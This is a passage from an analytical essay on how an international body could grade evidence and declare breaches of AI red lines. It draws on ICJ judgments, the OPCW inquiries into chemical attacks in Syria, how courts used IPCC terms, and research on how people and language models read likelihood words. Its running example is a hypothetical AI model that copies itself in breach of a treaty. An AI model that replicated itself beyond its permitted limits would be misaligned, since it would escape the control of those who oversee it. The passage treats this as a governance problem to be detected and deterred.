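| Full fine at 50% or above | $90 million | $10 million | $80 million |

The scaled fine deters least because it reduces the fine for developers who are almost certainly guilty and also fines those who are probably innocent. With other numbers it could deter better than the 90% verdict, but for the same maximum fine, it can't deter better than a verdict with a well-chosen threshold. The 50% verdict deters best here, though it also fines ten innocent developers instead of four. Deterrence therefore supports a verdict, but not necessarily one with a high threshold.

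A more political argument for a yes-or-no verdict is that it helps ensure equal treatment. If governments receive a probability and choose their own response, they might send a mild warning to an ally's developer but ban a rival's, even if the probability of a breach is 70% in both cases. A verdict with fixed consequences leaves less room for favouritism, but so would a fixed schedule of responses to graded findings. The argument therefore supports settling the consequences in advance more than it supports a yes-or-no verdict. Governments could also put pressure on the investigators before the verdict.

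Supporters of grading will find it harder to answer the objection that it is unfair to the accused. *Corfu Channel Case*, a commentary on the 1949 judgment, points out that states, like individuals, are presumed not to commit wrongful acts. A public finding that a developer is "30% likely" to have crossed a red line is hard to reconcile with that presumption. Customers may leave even though nobody has proved anything, and it is unclear what the developer would have to show on appeal to get the figure removed. When a body gives verdicts under a published standard, the accused at least knows what the other side must prove. Some guilty developers will go free under this system, including the one judged 85% likely to have committed a breach, as some guilty defendants do in criminal trials.

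Under the presumption, a developer need not benefit from deleting its logs. In the Uganda case, the judges repeated that they may not presume that missing evidence would have supported either side. But the Corfu judgment allows more inference when the accused controls the evidence, and a state cannot satisfy a request for an explanation by saying it does not know. A body that applied the same approach to a company could demand an explanation and draw firmer conclusions from the remaining server records and witnesses, but it would not convict the company for the missing logs alone.

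### Thin evidence and a smaller sum

The Uganda judgment also suggests that international law does not deal only in yes or no. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held Uganda responsible for serious violations during the war of 1998 to 2003. The two governments then failed to agree on compensation, so the judges set it about twenty years after the events, when much of the evidence had been lost. The DRC claimed 180,000 civilian deaths, but the judges thought the evidence supported a figure between 10,000 and 15,000, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *UN court orders Uganda pay DRC 325m war compensation*. They estimated that the fighting had displaced between 100,000 and 500,000 people in Ituri, the district that Uganda had occupied. The court awarded a single sum of $225 million for all harm to people, out of a total of $325 million.

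The judges reasoned that, in exceptional cases, they could award such a sum "within the range of possibilities indicated by the evidence", taking fairness into account. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ’s Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* identifies this as the key step in their reasoning. The judges followed earlier bodies, such as the commission that handled claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia. When there were many victims, those bodies had accepted weaker proof and reduced the awards to account for the uncertainty.

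Doubt therefore lowered what Uganda paid without reducing it to zero. But the judges reserved this method for cases where the evidence "leaves no doubt" that a wrongful act caused an injury. The court had already given its verdict on responsibility in 2005, and the judges graded only the size of the harm. An inquiry into a self-copying model could likewise establish the breach first and then report that the copies had damaged between 1,000 and 5,000 computers.

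The judges also refused a request that looks like partial liability. The DRC blamed some of the damage on Uganda together with other states or with armed groups that Uganda had not supported, and it wanted Uganda to pay for 45% of that damage. The judges found that the figure had "no basis in law or in fact", but added that the involvement of others did not release Uganda from all liability. The 45% was supposed to be the share of Congolese territory under Ugandan influence, so the ruling does not reject liability in proportion to probability. It does suggest that a percentage needs a better link to the wrongful act before judges will order payment based on it.

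### Private developers and the duty to prevent

The developer in the invented case is a private company, but the 2001 articles are about states. National authorities can fine the company under their own laws, as European regulators can under the AI Act. The company's home state is responsible for its conduct only if that conduct is attributable to the state, for instance because the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Hosting or taxing the company does not make its conduct attributable to the state.

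The Ugandan case shows how strict the test for attribution is. Outside Ituri, Uganda supported rebel groups but did not control them, so the court did not attribute their conduct to Uganda and awarded nothing for the damage they caused. Uganda did break international law by training and supporting one armed group. By analogy, a government that supplied a company with chips for a forbidden AI system might be responsible for supplying them, but not for everything the company then did.

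A treaty meant to hold governments to account for private laboratories needs to give those governments a duty of their own. This is usually a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent a harm but not to guarantee that it won't happen. The International Court of Justice relied on this standard in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. In 2005 the court held that Uganda, as the occupying power in Ituri, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had failed in a similar "duty of vigilance", which covered the conduct of rebel groups and private persons. At the compensation stage, Uganda then had to prove that a particular injury in Ituri did not result from that failure. An AI treaty could reverse the burden of proof in the same way for a government that had already failed to supervise its developers, though the judges based the reversal on the special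 position of an occupying power.

Rules like these make risk part of the obligation, so investigators have to judge how serious the danger was and whether the precautions were good enough. Both are matters of degree, but investigators can still reach a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose governments must ensure that no licensed model copies itself in more than one in 1,000 test runs, on average. If inspectors run a model 1,000 times and it copies itself in 30 runs, the breach is beyond serious doubt. If it copies itself in two, they can't be sure, because a model exactly at the permitted limit would copy itself at least twice in about 26% of such tests. The rule contains a probability in both cases, but the standard of proof would decide the verdict only in the second.

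Due diligence is also weaker than a red line, because a model's home state would have broken no rule if the model escaped despite every reasonable precaution. Governments could combine a flat prohibition for developers with a duty of supervision for themselves. Investigators would then have to give two verdicts, and might find that the company had breached the prohibition but that its government had done everything it reasonably could to prevent the breach.

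## The case for grading the facts and deciding separately

Investigators rarely have evidence that settles a case completely, but the rules on breaches require a yes or a no. The third view assigns grading the evidence and declaring a breach to different bodies. A finding body publishes a graded finding but does not decide whether there was a breach. A deciding body, made up of governments or judges, compares that finding with a threshold the treaty published in advance and decides whether to declare a breach.

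Suppose the treaty on self-copying models sets thresholds of 60% for suspending access and 90% for sanctions. The finding body puts the probability of a breach at 85%, based on robust evidence. The deciding body would suspend access but not impose sanctions. If the outcome seemed wrong, critics would know whether to attack the estimate or the threshold.

The idea of grading the facts and deciding separately is older than the debate about AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency divides its work between inspectors and a Board, and the inquiries into chemical attacks in Syria show in detail how such a division affects a finding.

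### Three inquiries on Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans those weapons. Its Fact-Finding Mission in Syria determines whether anyone has used toxic chemicals as weapons (OPCW, 2024). The mission could find that an incident involved such use, or "likely" did, but it had no mandate to say who was responsible.

In August 2015 the UN Security Council created another body for that purpose, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, calls this mandate unique among UN and OPCW inquiries into chemical weapons. The three-member panel that led the Mechanism had no precedent to follow, so it devised its own scale. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Third report of the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2016) lists three levels of support for a finding:

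- overwhelming evidence, meaning "highly convincing"
- substantial evidence, meaning "very solid"
- sufficient evidence, meaning credible and reliable enough to find that a party was involved

If the evidence fell short of all three, the panel reported that it was insufficient.

The Mechanism's mandate ended in November 2017. In June 2019 the OPCW's own Investigation and Identification Team began work on cases that the Mechanism had not concluded. The team uses a single standard, "reasonable grounds", which the OPCW (2023) says international fact-finding bodies consistently adopt. The team cannot assign criminal responsibility to individuals or make final findings of non-compliance with the treaty. The OPCW (2026) repeated these limits in a January report on a 2016 incident at Kafr Zeita.

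The Mechanism's levels describe the quality of the evidence, so they resemble confidence levels more than likelihood terms. None has a number attached. "Reasonable grounds" is a threshold, so a team that applies it gives a yes-or-no answer about the facts. After 2017, the inquiries into responsibility kept the division of labour but stopped grading the evidence.

They never settled on a common vocabulary either. A UN mission that investigated the Ghouta attack of 2013 reported "clear and convincing evidence" of rockets containing the nerve agent sarin, according to Al-Bab's *Quick guide to chemical weapons investigations in Syria*. A reader can't tell whether that is stronger or weaker than "substantial evidence". In the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2017), even the Mechanism's panel strayed from its own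 three levels when it said it was "confident" that Islamic State had used mustard gas at Umm Hawsh.

### The grade for Sarmin

On 16 March 2015 a device fell through the ventilation shaft of a house in Sarmin, in Idlib province, and released a toxic substance with the characteristics of chlorine, killing the family of six inside. The Syrian government told the Mechanism that its forces had not flown that day, but provided no records. Witnesses reported a helicopter, other sources corroborated flights by government forces, and forensic experts found damage consistent with an object dropped from high altitude. The Mechanism found no evidence that opposition groups were operating helicopters there. It concluded that it had "sufficient" information to attribute the incident to a Syrian military helicopter.

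The Mechanism's panel reached the same grade in two of its eight other cases, blaming Syrian forces for one and Islamic State for the other. It was "close to" having sufficient information in three more, and had contradictory or insufficient information in the last three. The panel did not explain in the main text of its report what the Sarmin evidence lacked to be graded "substantial".

Grading was most useful when the panel named no one responsible. In Qmenas, also on 16 March 2015, it determined that a government helicopter had dropped a device, but could not tell whether the device held chlorine or explosives. In Al-Tamanah, in April 2014, it could not establish that any aircraft had flown. A body limited to verdicts would have reported "no breach established" for both. The panel recommended further investigation of Qmenas but not of Al-Tamanah.

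The Security Council considered the findings on 30 August 2016, according to the United Nations' *Joint Investigative Mechanism Presents Its Third Report to Security Council* (2016). A week later Mikhail Ulyanov, a senior Russian foreign ministry official, told TASS that the accusations against the Syrian authorities were not "convincing enough", and the agency reported that he saw no grounds for sanctions. The Council later extended the Mechanism's mandate until November 2017. The panel had devised its levels after the Council created it, and no rule tied "sufficient" evidence to any response, so Russia, which can veto sanctions, could choose its own standard after reading the findings. The Syrian case had the separate bodies that the third view calls for, but no published threshold.

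The inquiries also show how doubt can disappear when one body passes its work to another. The Mechanism started from the mission's conclusions and accepted its evidence "as is", without reviewing its sources or methods. Suppose the mission is 80% sure that an incident was a chemical attack, and the Mechanism is 80% sure that, if it was, the government carried it out. The probability that the government carried out a chemical attack is then

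0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

Each body's finding could pass a 75% threshold even though the accusation as a whole would fail it. The panel did not always assume the mission was right. The mission had found that chemicals were at least likely used in Al-Tamanah, but for the April incident the panel could neither confirm nor exclude a chemical attack. A treaty on AI red lines could avoid the threshold problem by requiring one estimate for the whole accusation.

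### What courts did with climate grades

Courts have gone further than the Security Council in basing decisions on graded findings. JURIST's *ECHR rules Switzerland violated human rights in climate change case* (2024) reports that in April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found, by 16 votes to 1, that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life by doing too little about climate change. The main applicant was the association KlimaSeniorinnen. In effect, the judges decided the case using graded findings from a separate body, the IPCC.

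*Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, contains eighteen paragraphs on the facts of climate change, many with the IPCC's labels in brackets. The judges noted, for example, that existing policies would lead to a median warming of 3.2°C by 2100 ("medium confidence"). But they did not explain the labels in those paragraphs or say there how much confidence a finding needs before a court may rely on it. At one point they listed several graded findings and then restated them without grades, as a path to "very significant adverse impacts".

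Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court had used the IPCC's work in 2020 to reach the opposite result. It relied on an estimate that warming would reach 1.5°C around 2040, with a "likely range" of 2030 to 2052. From this it concluded that the world still had some time before passing the Paris Agreement's limit of "well below 2°C", and that the women's rights were not yet affected strongly enough for a claim. According to the European Court of Human Rights' press release *Judgment Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the Strasbourg judges later criticised the Swiss courts for ignoring "compelling scientific evidence".

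The courts disagreed mainly about what the law required, and a more precise definition of "likely" would not have resolved that. Switzerland acknowledged in its own submissions that it had narrowly missed its 2020 target, cutting emissions by about 19% from 1990 levels instead of 20%, so nobody needed a probability to know what it had done. In an inquiry into a self-copying model, by contrast, the rule would usually be clear, but there would be serious doubt about what the developer did.

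The ICJ treated the IPCC's terms in much the same way in its climate advisory opinion of July 2025. The judges had met privately with nine IPCC scientists the previous November, an unusual step, according to Carbon Brief's *ICJ*. In the opinion, they noted that the IPCC states its findings either as facts or with a level of confidence. They relied primarily on its reports because the participants in the proceedings agreed that these were the best available science.

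The judges repeated "high confidence" many times in their summary of the science, but they set no minimum grade and gave no visible extra weight to findings with higher grades. They also began with flat statements, writing that heatwaves and droughts "are becoming more frequent and intense" and reporting only later that human influence had "likely" raised the chance of such events. Neither court used the confidence terms to decide which findings it could accept. That did little harm where the central findings were beyond serious dispute, but their approach gives no guidance to a body deciding on an accusation that is 70% likely to be true.

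The ICJ drew legal conclusions from the science. In Völkerrechtsblog's *On the Science-Coloured Glasses of the ICJ* (2025), the lawyer Katalin Sulyok lists several, including that states must meet a strict standard of due diligence because every fraction of a degree of warming matters. She also explains that the scientists could not have decided the legal questions themselves, because every tonne of greenhouse gas contributes to warming but only emissions that breach a state's obligations are wrongful. Two judges used different parts of the IPCC's emissions data to support different views of responsibility. Judge Yusuf emphasised historical emissions, to which rich countries contributed most, while Judge Nolte emphasised the large share released since 1990.

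The judges did not decide whether any particular state had committed a breach. Their opinion therefore supports using graded science to work out what a rule requires, but it is weaker support for using graded evidence to convict somebody of breaking one.

### A pass mark for AI systems

The closest proposal about AI concerns certification before release, not breaches. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set the standard and a statistical test check whether a system meets it. The authority sets the highest failure probability it will accept, δ, and the range of conditions in which the system must work, such as glare or a scratched lens for a car's camera. The developer then calculates an upper bound on the failure rate under those conditions, and the system passes only if the bound is no higher than δ.

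The tester doesn't need access to the system's internals. For an image classifier, the tester makes many slightly altered copies of a picture and records the highest score the system gives any wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the tester can calculate how often such alterations would cause a mistake. The tester repeats this for a random sample of pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

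That margin comes from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. If the authority accepts a 1% risk that the true failure rate is above the bound, then even a system with an average failure rate of zero in the sample needs at least

ln(100) / (2δ²)

pictures to pass. The table compares this with a simpler test, which runs the system repeatedly and allows no failures at all:

| Highest acceptable failure rate (δ) | Pictures needed under Hoeffding | Failure-free runs needed in a simple count |
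|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 23,000 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 2.3 million | 4,603 |
| 1 in a billion | about 2.3 billion billion | about 4.6 billion |

Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an automatic braking system and the aviation limit of one failure in a billion operating hours. If that limit is read as one failure in a billion pictures, no developer could collect enough pictures. They present the example as a proof of concept and acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are very conservative.

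Language models are harder to certify. When researchers tested them by randomly changing characters in a sentence, the scores often did not follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee failed. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values in a check that covered every variation. The method also leaves out deliberate attacks, which would matter for many red lines because people may try to make a model cross them.

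An investigator of breaches could adopt certification's division of labour without its test. In certification, δ is a tolerated failure rate. A ban without exceptions tolerates no failures, so whoever writes it would instead have to set how sure the deciding body must be that a breach took place. Missing evidence also has opposite effects in the two settings. A developer who can't provide enough evidence of safety gets no certificate, but an accused developer normally goes free if investigators can't gather enough evidence of guilt.

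### The politics of the threshold

Critics can reply that setting a threshold is a political choice presented as a technical one. A treaty that requires 80% certainty before suspending access protects developers more, and the public less, than one that requires 60%, and scientists cannot determine which threshold is right.

Levy and Perl agree that this is a value judgment, and argue that authorities should therefore make it openly. They compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in exchange for mobility. A body that issues only verdicts makes the same choice but may never state it, which was Judge Higgins's complaint about the *Oil Platforms* judgment. A threshold in a treaty is at least open to argument. Governments would also set it before they knew whose developer would be accused, although a country with most of the leading developers could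 guess, and would probably press for a high threshold.

Some of the choice would remain hidden, however. Levy and Perl warn that a certificate means little if the authority picks the wrong range of test conditions. A breach inquiry similarly depends on how the offence is defined, for example whether a model has "copied itself" if the copy never ran. The separation is also imperfect, because investigators who know that suspension starts at 60% also know that an estimate of 62% would lead to it. The treaty could require investigators to record individual estimates before any discussion and then publish the spread. This would make late adjustments easier to spot but would not stop an investigator from biasing the first estimate.

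### When governments refuse to decide

A deciding body can also ignore a finding. In Syria, the Security Council did so and also let the mandate of the body that made the finding expire. On 4 April 2017, people in the town of Khan Shaykhun were exposed to sarin or a similar substance, and some died. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission concluded that this could only have been the use of a chemical weapon. That October, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism blamed the Syrian government, and Syria and Russia accused the Mechanism of bias (Al-Bab, 2020).

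On 16 November the Council failed to renew the Mechanism's mandate. Russia used its veto three times within a month during these discussions, according to *The End of OPCW-UN mechanism. What Stands Behind the Russian “No”?*, an article from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Russian think tank. The article defends the vetoes and accuses the Mechanism of leaving out contradictory interviews and overlooking experts' doubts about the satellite images. The Mechanism could have answered these complaints about evidence in a further report if its mandate had been renewed.

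The Mechanism was vulnerable because the Council controlled both its mandate and the response to its findings. The OPCW set up its own Investigation and Identification Team over the opposition of Syria and its allies, and the team was still publishing findings in January 2026. An AI treaty could similarly give its fact-finding body a permanent mandate and its own budget. This would let the body keep reporting, but it would not make anyone act on its findings. When the team reported in 2023 on the attack in Douma, the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, said that "the world now knows the facts" and that it was up to the international community to take action.

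A single body with the power to declare a breach could have issued its verdict without waiting for the Council, but it could not have forced the Council to impose sanctions. Individual governments can use a graded finding to justify lawful but unfriendly steps, such as refusing to buy a model, even if the deciding body never meets.

Negotiators could also have suspension take effect once a finding passed the threshold, unless two-thirds of the deciding body voted to stop it. No government could then block it alone. But because the finding would almost automatically lead to suspension, governments that wanted to protect a developer would pressure the investigators instead. Powerful states would also have to give up their veto over measures against their own AI companies, and Russia was unwilling to give up its veto even over an inquiry into sarin.

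## Whether readers take the terms as defined

If a finding body calls a breach "very unlikely", the term helps only readers who take it to mean roughly the probability the investigators had in mind. A deciding body could ask for the number, but newspapers, customers and most governments would probably see only the words. Psychologists have studied for more than fifty years how people interpret such words, and several teams have tested the IPCC's vocabulary. None of the experiments described here involved an accusation, so they apply to AI red lines only by analogy.

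### The pull towards 50%

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers used a slider to mark the probability they thought the report's authors had intended, and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the sentences. A second group could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and two more groups saw a range of numbers printed beside each term.

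The table below sets the median answers against the IPCC's definitions and against those of ICD 203, the US intelligence directive, which the experiment did not test:

| Term | IPCC (2007) | ICD 203 | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, numbers beside the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 80–95% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 55–80% | 67% | 70% |
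| Unlikely | under 33% | 20–45% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 5–20% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no numbers, the median reader took both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean one chance in three. The median error for "very likely" was much smaller, but a quarter of the readers put the term below 70%. The researchers had rewritten four sentences to get enough negative terms, which produced some awkward double negatives. These might explain part of the error for the low-probability terms, although the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

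Suppose investigators put the probability of a breach at 5% and report that it is "very unlikely". Under the invented weights used earlier, 5% justifies only written questions, but a reader who takes the term to mean 33% would want an inspection. If the investigators were instead 95% sure and reported "very likely", a reader who takes that to mean 70% would support suspending access to the model but would think sanctions excessive.

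Readers' interpretations of "very likely" and "likely" fall near the middle of the ICD 203 ranges, but below or at the very edge of the IPCC's. This counts in favour of the ICD 203 definitions, though people might read an intelligence estimate differently from a climate report. Interpretations of "very unlikely" fall outside the defined range on both scales.

*Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, Por and Broomell, 2012) also found that people read the terms as closer to 50% than intended. Its sample was nationally representative of Americans, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). People's readings were associated with their ideology and their views on climate change, whereas the Illinois experiment had found no consistent link. By the time Budescu (2016) addressed an IPCC meeting in Oslo,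 the samples covered some two dozen countries, and people in all of them read the terms as "much closer to 50%" than intended.

If readers' prior views affect how they interpret a sentence about heat waves, those views will probably also affect how they interpret a sentence about a national champion. Readers in the accused developer's home country could take "likely" to mean a lower probability than readers in a rival country would. That difference would give each government some public support for the response it already preferred.

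### Numbers beside the words

Readers in the Illinois experiment did only slightly better when they had the table of definitions, although the usual defence of a fixed vocabulary is that readers can look terms up. Budescu and colleagues checked whether the whole range of values a reader gave for a term fell inside the official range. It did for 13% of answers from people without the table and 19% from people with it. For "very likely", the figures were 3% and 6%.

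Printing the numbers in the sentence itself worked better. It cut the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%, and brought the median estimate for "very unlikely" down from 33% to 17%, which is still above the "less than 10%" printed next to the term. Half of the readers who saw the numbers still put some of the terms in the wrong order, compared with 64% of those who saw none. Many readers will therefore misjudge a finding even when the number is printed with it.

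In a 2012 experiment, Budescu, Por and Broomell found that readers interpreted the terms more consistently, and closer to the IPCC's definitions, when they saw numbers alongside the words. This held regardless of the readers' ideology or environmental views. That is a stronger reason to print numbers in breach findings, because much of the audience will have taken a side before the finding appears.

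The width of the printed range also affects how readers interpret a term. One of the Illinois groups saw narrower ranges than the IPCC's official ones, such as a range of five percentage points for "very likely". The values these readers thought plausible for that term spanned 11 points, compared with 23 among readers who saw the official range. Budescu and colleagues therefore suggest varying the width with the evidence, writing "likely (66–85%)" for one finding and "likely (80–90%)" for another. A breach panel could do the same to show how good its evidence is without a separate confidence label, which the DIA's readers had not much liked.

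Another option is to change the definitions instead of teaching them. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built vocabularies from evidence about what people already take the words to mean. People understood these better than the official vocabularies of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence Intelligence. A new AI inspectorate could adopt this method more easily than an agency that has been issuing reports for decades.

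The IPCC amended its guidance partly in response to the 2009 experiment, according to *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I* (Shaping Tomorrow's World). But the 2010 version still lets authors print a term without its range. Budescu, Por and Broomell also suspect that most people will find its nested ranges confusing, though they had no data on this.

Assigning numbers to the terms won't help if readers disagree about what the finding refers to. The Illinois readers gave "likely" a higher value in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a specific rise in sea level. This might be because the first event was vague, although the two sentences also differed in other ways. A panel should therefore define the alleged act precisely before it grades the likelihood.

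### What "unlikely" suggests besides a number

Two phrases that express the same probability can still leave different impressions. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants, comparing "unlikely", the IPCC's term, with phrases such as "there is a small probability".

In the first experiment, 301 UK residents read these phrases as probabilities of between 15% and 19% on average. But when participants had to complete a sentence about a flood, 91% of those who saw "unlikely" chose a reason why it would not happen, compared with 43% of those who saw "a small probability". Participants also imagined a scientist in a televised discussion about warming. When the scientist called a rise of 3°C "unlikely", 53% thought the scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 26%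 when the scientist spoke of "a small probability".

A later experiment presented 802 people with one of four statements from the IPCC about the same projection. It asked how many scientists out of 100 would agree, and whether the statement drew attention to the warming happening or not happening:

| Statement about global warming | Scientists thought to agree, out of 100 | Readers who focused on it happening |
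|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely to reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability that it will reach 3°C | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will reach 3°C | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely that it will not reach 3°C | 40 | 39% |

So five investigators might all agree that the probability of a breach is 20%, write "unlikely", and leave the public thinking they were divided. The effect shrank or disappeared when the projected change was larger than participants had expected, so the wording might also matter less when an accusation is startling.

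Juanchich and colleagues recommend the positive phrases for climate hazards, because people should prepare for a disaster even if it has only a 20% chance of happening. They cite an earlier computer-game experiment in which players were less willing to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability".

The choice is harder for an accusation. "A small probability of a breach" keeps attention on the developer's possible guilt, while "a breach is unlikely" directs it towards innocence and so better fits the presumption of innocence. A bare percentage doesn't avoid the problem, because readers treated "10–33%" much like "a small probability". The main experiments did not test a combination such as "unlikely (20%)".

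These results partly support Sherman Kent's fear that readers would dismiss a 30% chance if an analyst called it "improbable". The Illinois readers did not underestimate "unlikely", which they put at about 33%, but a reader can give a reasonable number on a slider and still dismiss the possibility.

Negative wording also makes the numbers less reliable. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011), in *Never Say “Not”*, reanalysed the Illinois data and found that it impaired people's judgments. Wintle and others found in 2019 that a larger sample of the general public also departed further from the official definitions when the terms were negative, as Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) recount in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*

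Their paper also uses averages from 20 older studies, in which the probabilities people assigned to "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85%. On those averages, a reader told that the developer is "unlikely to be innocent" would infer a probability of guilt 15 points higher than one told that it is "likely to be guilty". The gap may depend on context, since the Illinois medians for the two terms add up to 100%.

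### Acting on a word

Misreading would matter less if people acted the same way whatever the format. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, tested this with 200 people in the UK. In each of five rounds, participants drew a lottery ticket that paid £2 if it won. They learned the chance of winning either as a number or as an IPCC term, then named the lowest price they would accept for the ticket. The researchers bought the ticket if a random offer was higher than that price, which gave participants a reason to state what the ticket was worth to them.

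A ticket with a 75% chance of winning is worth £1.50 on average. People who saw the number asked for £1.54, and people who saw "likely" asked for £1.40, a difference that could be chance. When Bodenberger and Thommes compared the number group with only those readers who had taken "likely" to mean 75–80%, and accounted for age and gender, the gap grew to 23 pence and became statistically significant. The gap was 14 pence at even odds, and there was no reliable difference at the other three levels.

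Their explanation is that people dislike not knowing the odds. A reader who correctly guesses that "likely" means 75% can't be sure of the guess, and so gives it less weight. If officials behave in the same way, a government that hears "likely" will respond less forcefully than one that hears "75%", even if its officials remember the definitions perfectly. The evidence is thin, though, because only 51 people saw the numbers, and they were pricing lottery tickets, not deciding whether to suspend a company's product.

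Bodenberger and Thommes also cite research showing that people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers. Vague words help speakers stay credible after a mistake. A breach panel would be tempted to use vague words for the same reason, and a treaty that required numbers would remove that temptation.

### The authors' own inconsistency

All of this assumes that the experts at least agree among themselves. In 2018, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed scientists who were writing for the IPCC. They paired "likely" and "very unlikely" with either "high confidence" or "medium confidence", and asked what range of probabilities each pair conveyed. The table gives the share of answers that fell inside the IPCC's official range:

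| Term | With high confidence | With medium confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 50% | 18% |
| Very unlikely | 42% | 20% |

The scoring was strict, since a range of 60–80% for "likely" counted as wrong. The guidance also tells authors to have at least high confidence before assigning a likelihood, so they may have had little practice with likelihoods stated at lower confidence. Still, the word "medium" made the authors' ranges wider and moved them towards 50%. Many of the IPCC's own authors evidently let the confidence level alter the probability, and a finding of "likely, with low confidence" would encourage readers to make the same error.

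Respondents also graded evidence in ways that the guidance does not allow. It requires them to withhold a confidence level when evidence is limited and agreement is low, but only 12% did so. Among physical scientists, 81% said that they followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with about half of the social scientists and engineers.

*Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) examined how authors used the terms in three IPCC special reports and interviewed some of them. The authors continued an earlier trend towards greater use of confidence terms, but the interviews revealed persistent confusion about how the scales differ. Some treated likelihood and confidence as interchangeable, as Kause and colleagues note, while others took confidence to be a separate judgment about the quality of the likelihood estimate. The second group would therefore need two labels for most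 statements where the first would need one, and a reader cannot tell which kind of author wrote a sentence.

The five investigators on a breach panel can train together and agree on what each term means before they see any evidence, which is much harder for the IPCC's hundreds of scientists from different disciplines. But if a new panel handled each accusation, panels could use the terms differently and give developers different grades for the same evidence.

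### Language models as readers

Officials may read a long finding through a language model's summary, so it matters whether models give the terms the same meaning. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, the newest of them GPT-5.5, to assign probabilities to 11 terms. The models ranked the terms in the same order as people do, but generally gave them higher probabilities. The biggest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. People also disagree with each other about this word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50%. A breach panel that cannot estimate the probability should therefore say so, and not use "possible" for this purpose as Kent did.

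The researchers also tested whether each model used the words consistently. They gave a model a number and asked for a matching word, then asked in a separate query what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Mistral-7B, a small open model, missed by 27 points, more than the 25 points it would have missed by if it had always answered "50%". A ministry that uses a small model to save money, or to keep a confidential finding on its own computers, could therefore get a badly distorted summary.

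Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more stable, but it is not a dependable check, because it also increased the differences between models and caused some strange failures. In one trial, gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how likely the text of the question was to occur in ordinary writing.

Models may also have a version of the bias that Budescu, Por and Broomell found in people. Petridis and colleagues describe earlier work by Belem and others in which models gave the same term a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they rated as true. The effect was much larger than in humans. Two models with different training data might therefore draw different probabilities from the same sentence about a developer.

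If an official asks a model to assess the evidence, the confidence terms in its answer may not have the meanings given in the panel's table of definitions. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human ratings of 115 expressions of uncertainty and used them to interpret the answers of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. In seven of eight combinations of model and test, the words gave some indication of whether an answer was correct, but on one set of school-level maths problems, GPT-4o's words were a worse guide than chance. The models also often used "possible" when they were much less uncertain than a human using the word would be. Both models are now old, and newer ones may use these terms more accurately.

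### Wording a breach finding

Readers who misinterpret a finding on an AI red line may keep suspecting an innocent developer whose breach was judged "very unlikely", or give a guilty one whose breach was judged "very likely" the benefit of doubt that the investigators don't have. The simplest remedy is to put the number in the sentence, for example "a breach is very unlikely (about 5%)". A table of definitions at the back of the report is a poor substitute. The panel could print a wider range where the evidence is thin, and it should avoid "possible" altogether.

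This advice rests mostly on tests of ordinary readers in the United States and Britain. Juanchich and colleagues call for tests on policy-makers. Diplomats and judges would have more influence than the general public over what happens to an accused developer, and their training might make them read the terms more carefully or differently. Negotiators could test this before they adopt a vocabulary. Most of the Illinois volunteers finished in under 45 minutes, so a similar test with sentences about a self-copying model would fit into one afternoon of treaty talks.

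## Whether the terms survive translation

An international body would have to publish its breach findings in several languages. The United Nations has six official languages, and the IPCC translates its reports into all of them, as Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) note in *Lost in translation*. If a translator replaces "unlikely" with a stronger or weaker word, two governments can read the same finding carefully and still disagree about how probable the breach is.

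### Which version counts

Under Article 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, when states authenticate a treaty in more than one language, each version has equal authority unless the treaty provides, or the parties agree, that one prevails. Interpreters presume that the terms mean the same in every version. If they find a difference that the ordinary methods of interpretation can't remove, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts, given the treaty's object and purpose.

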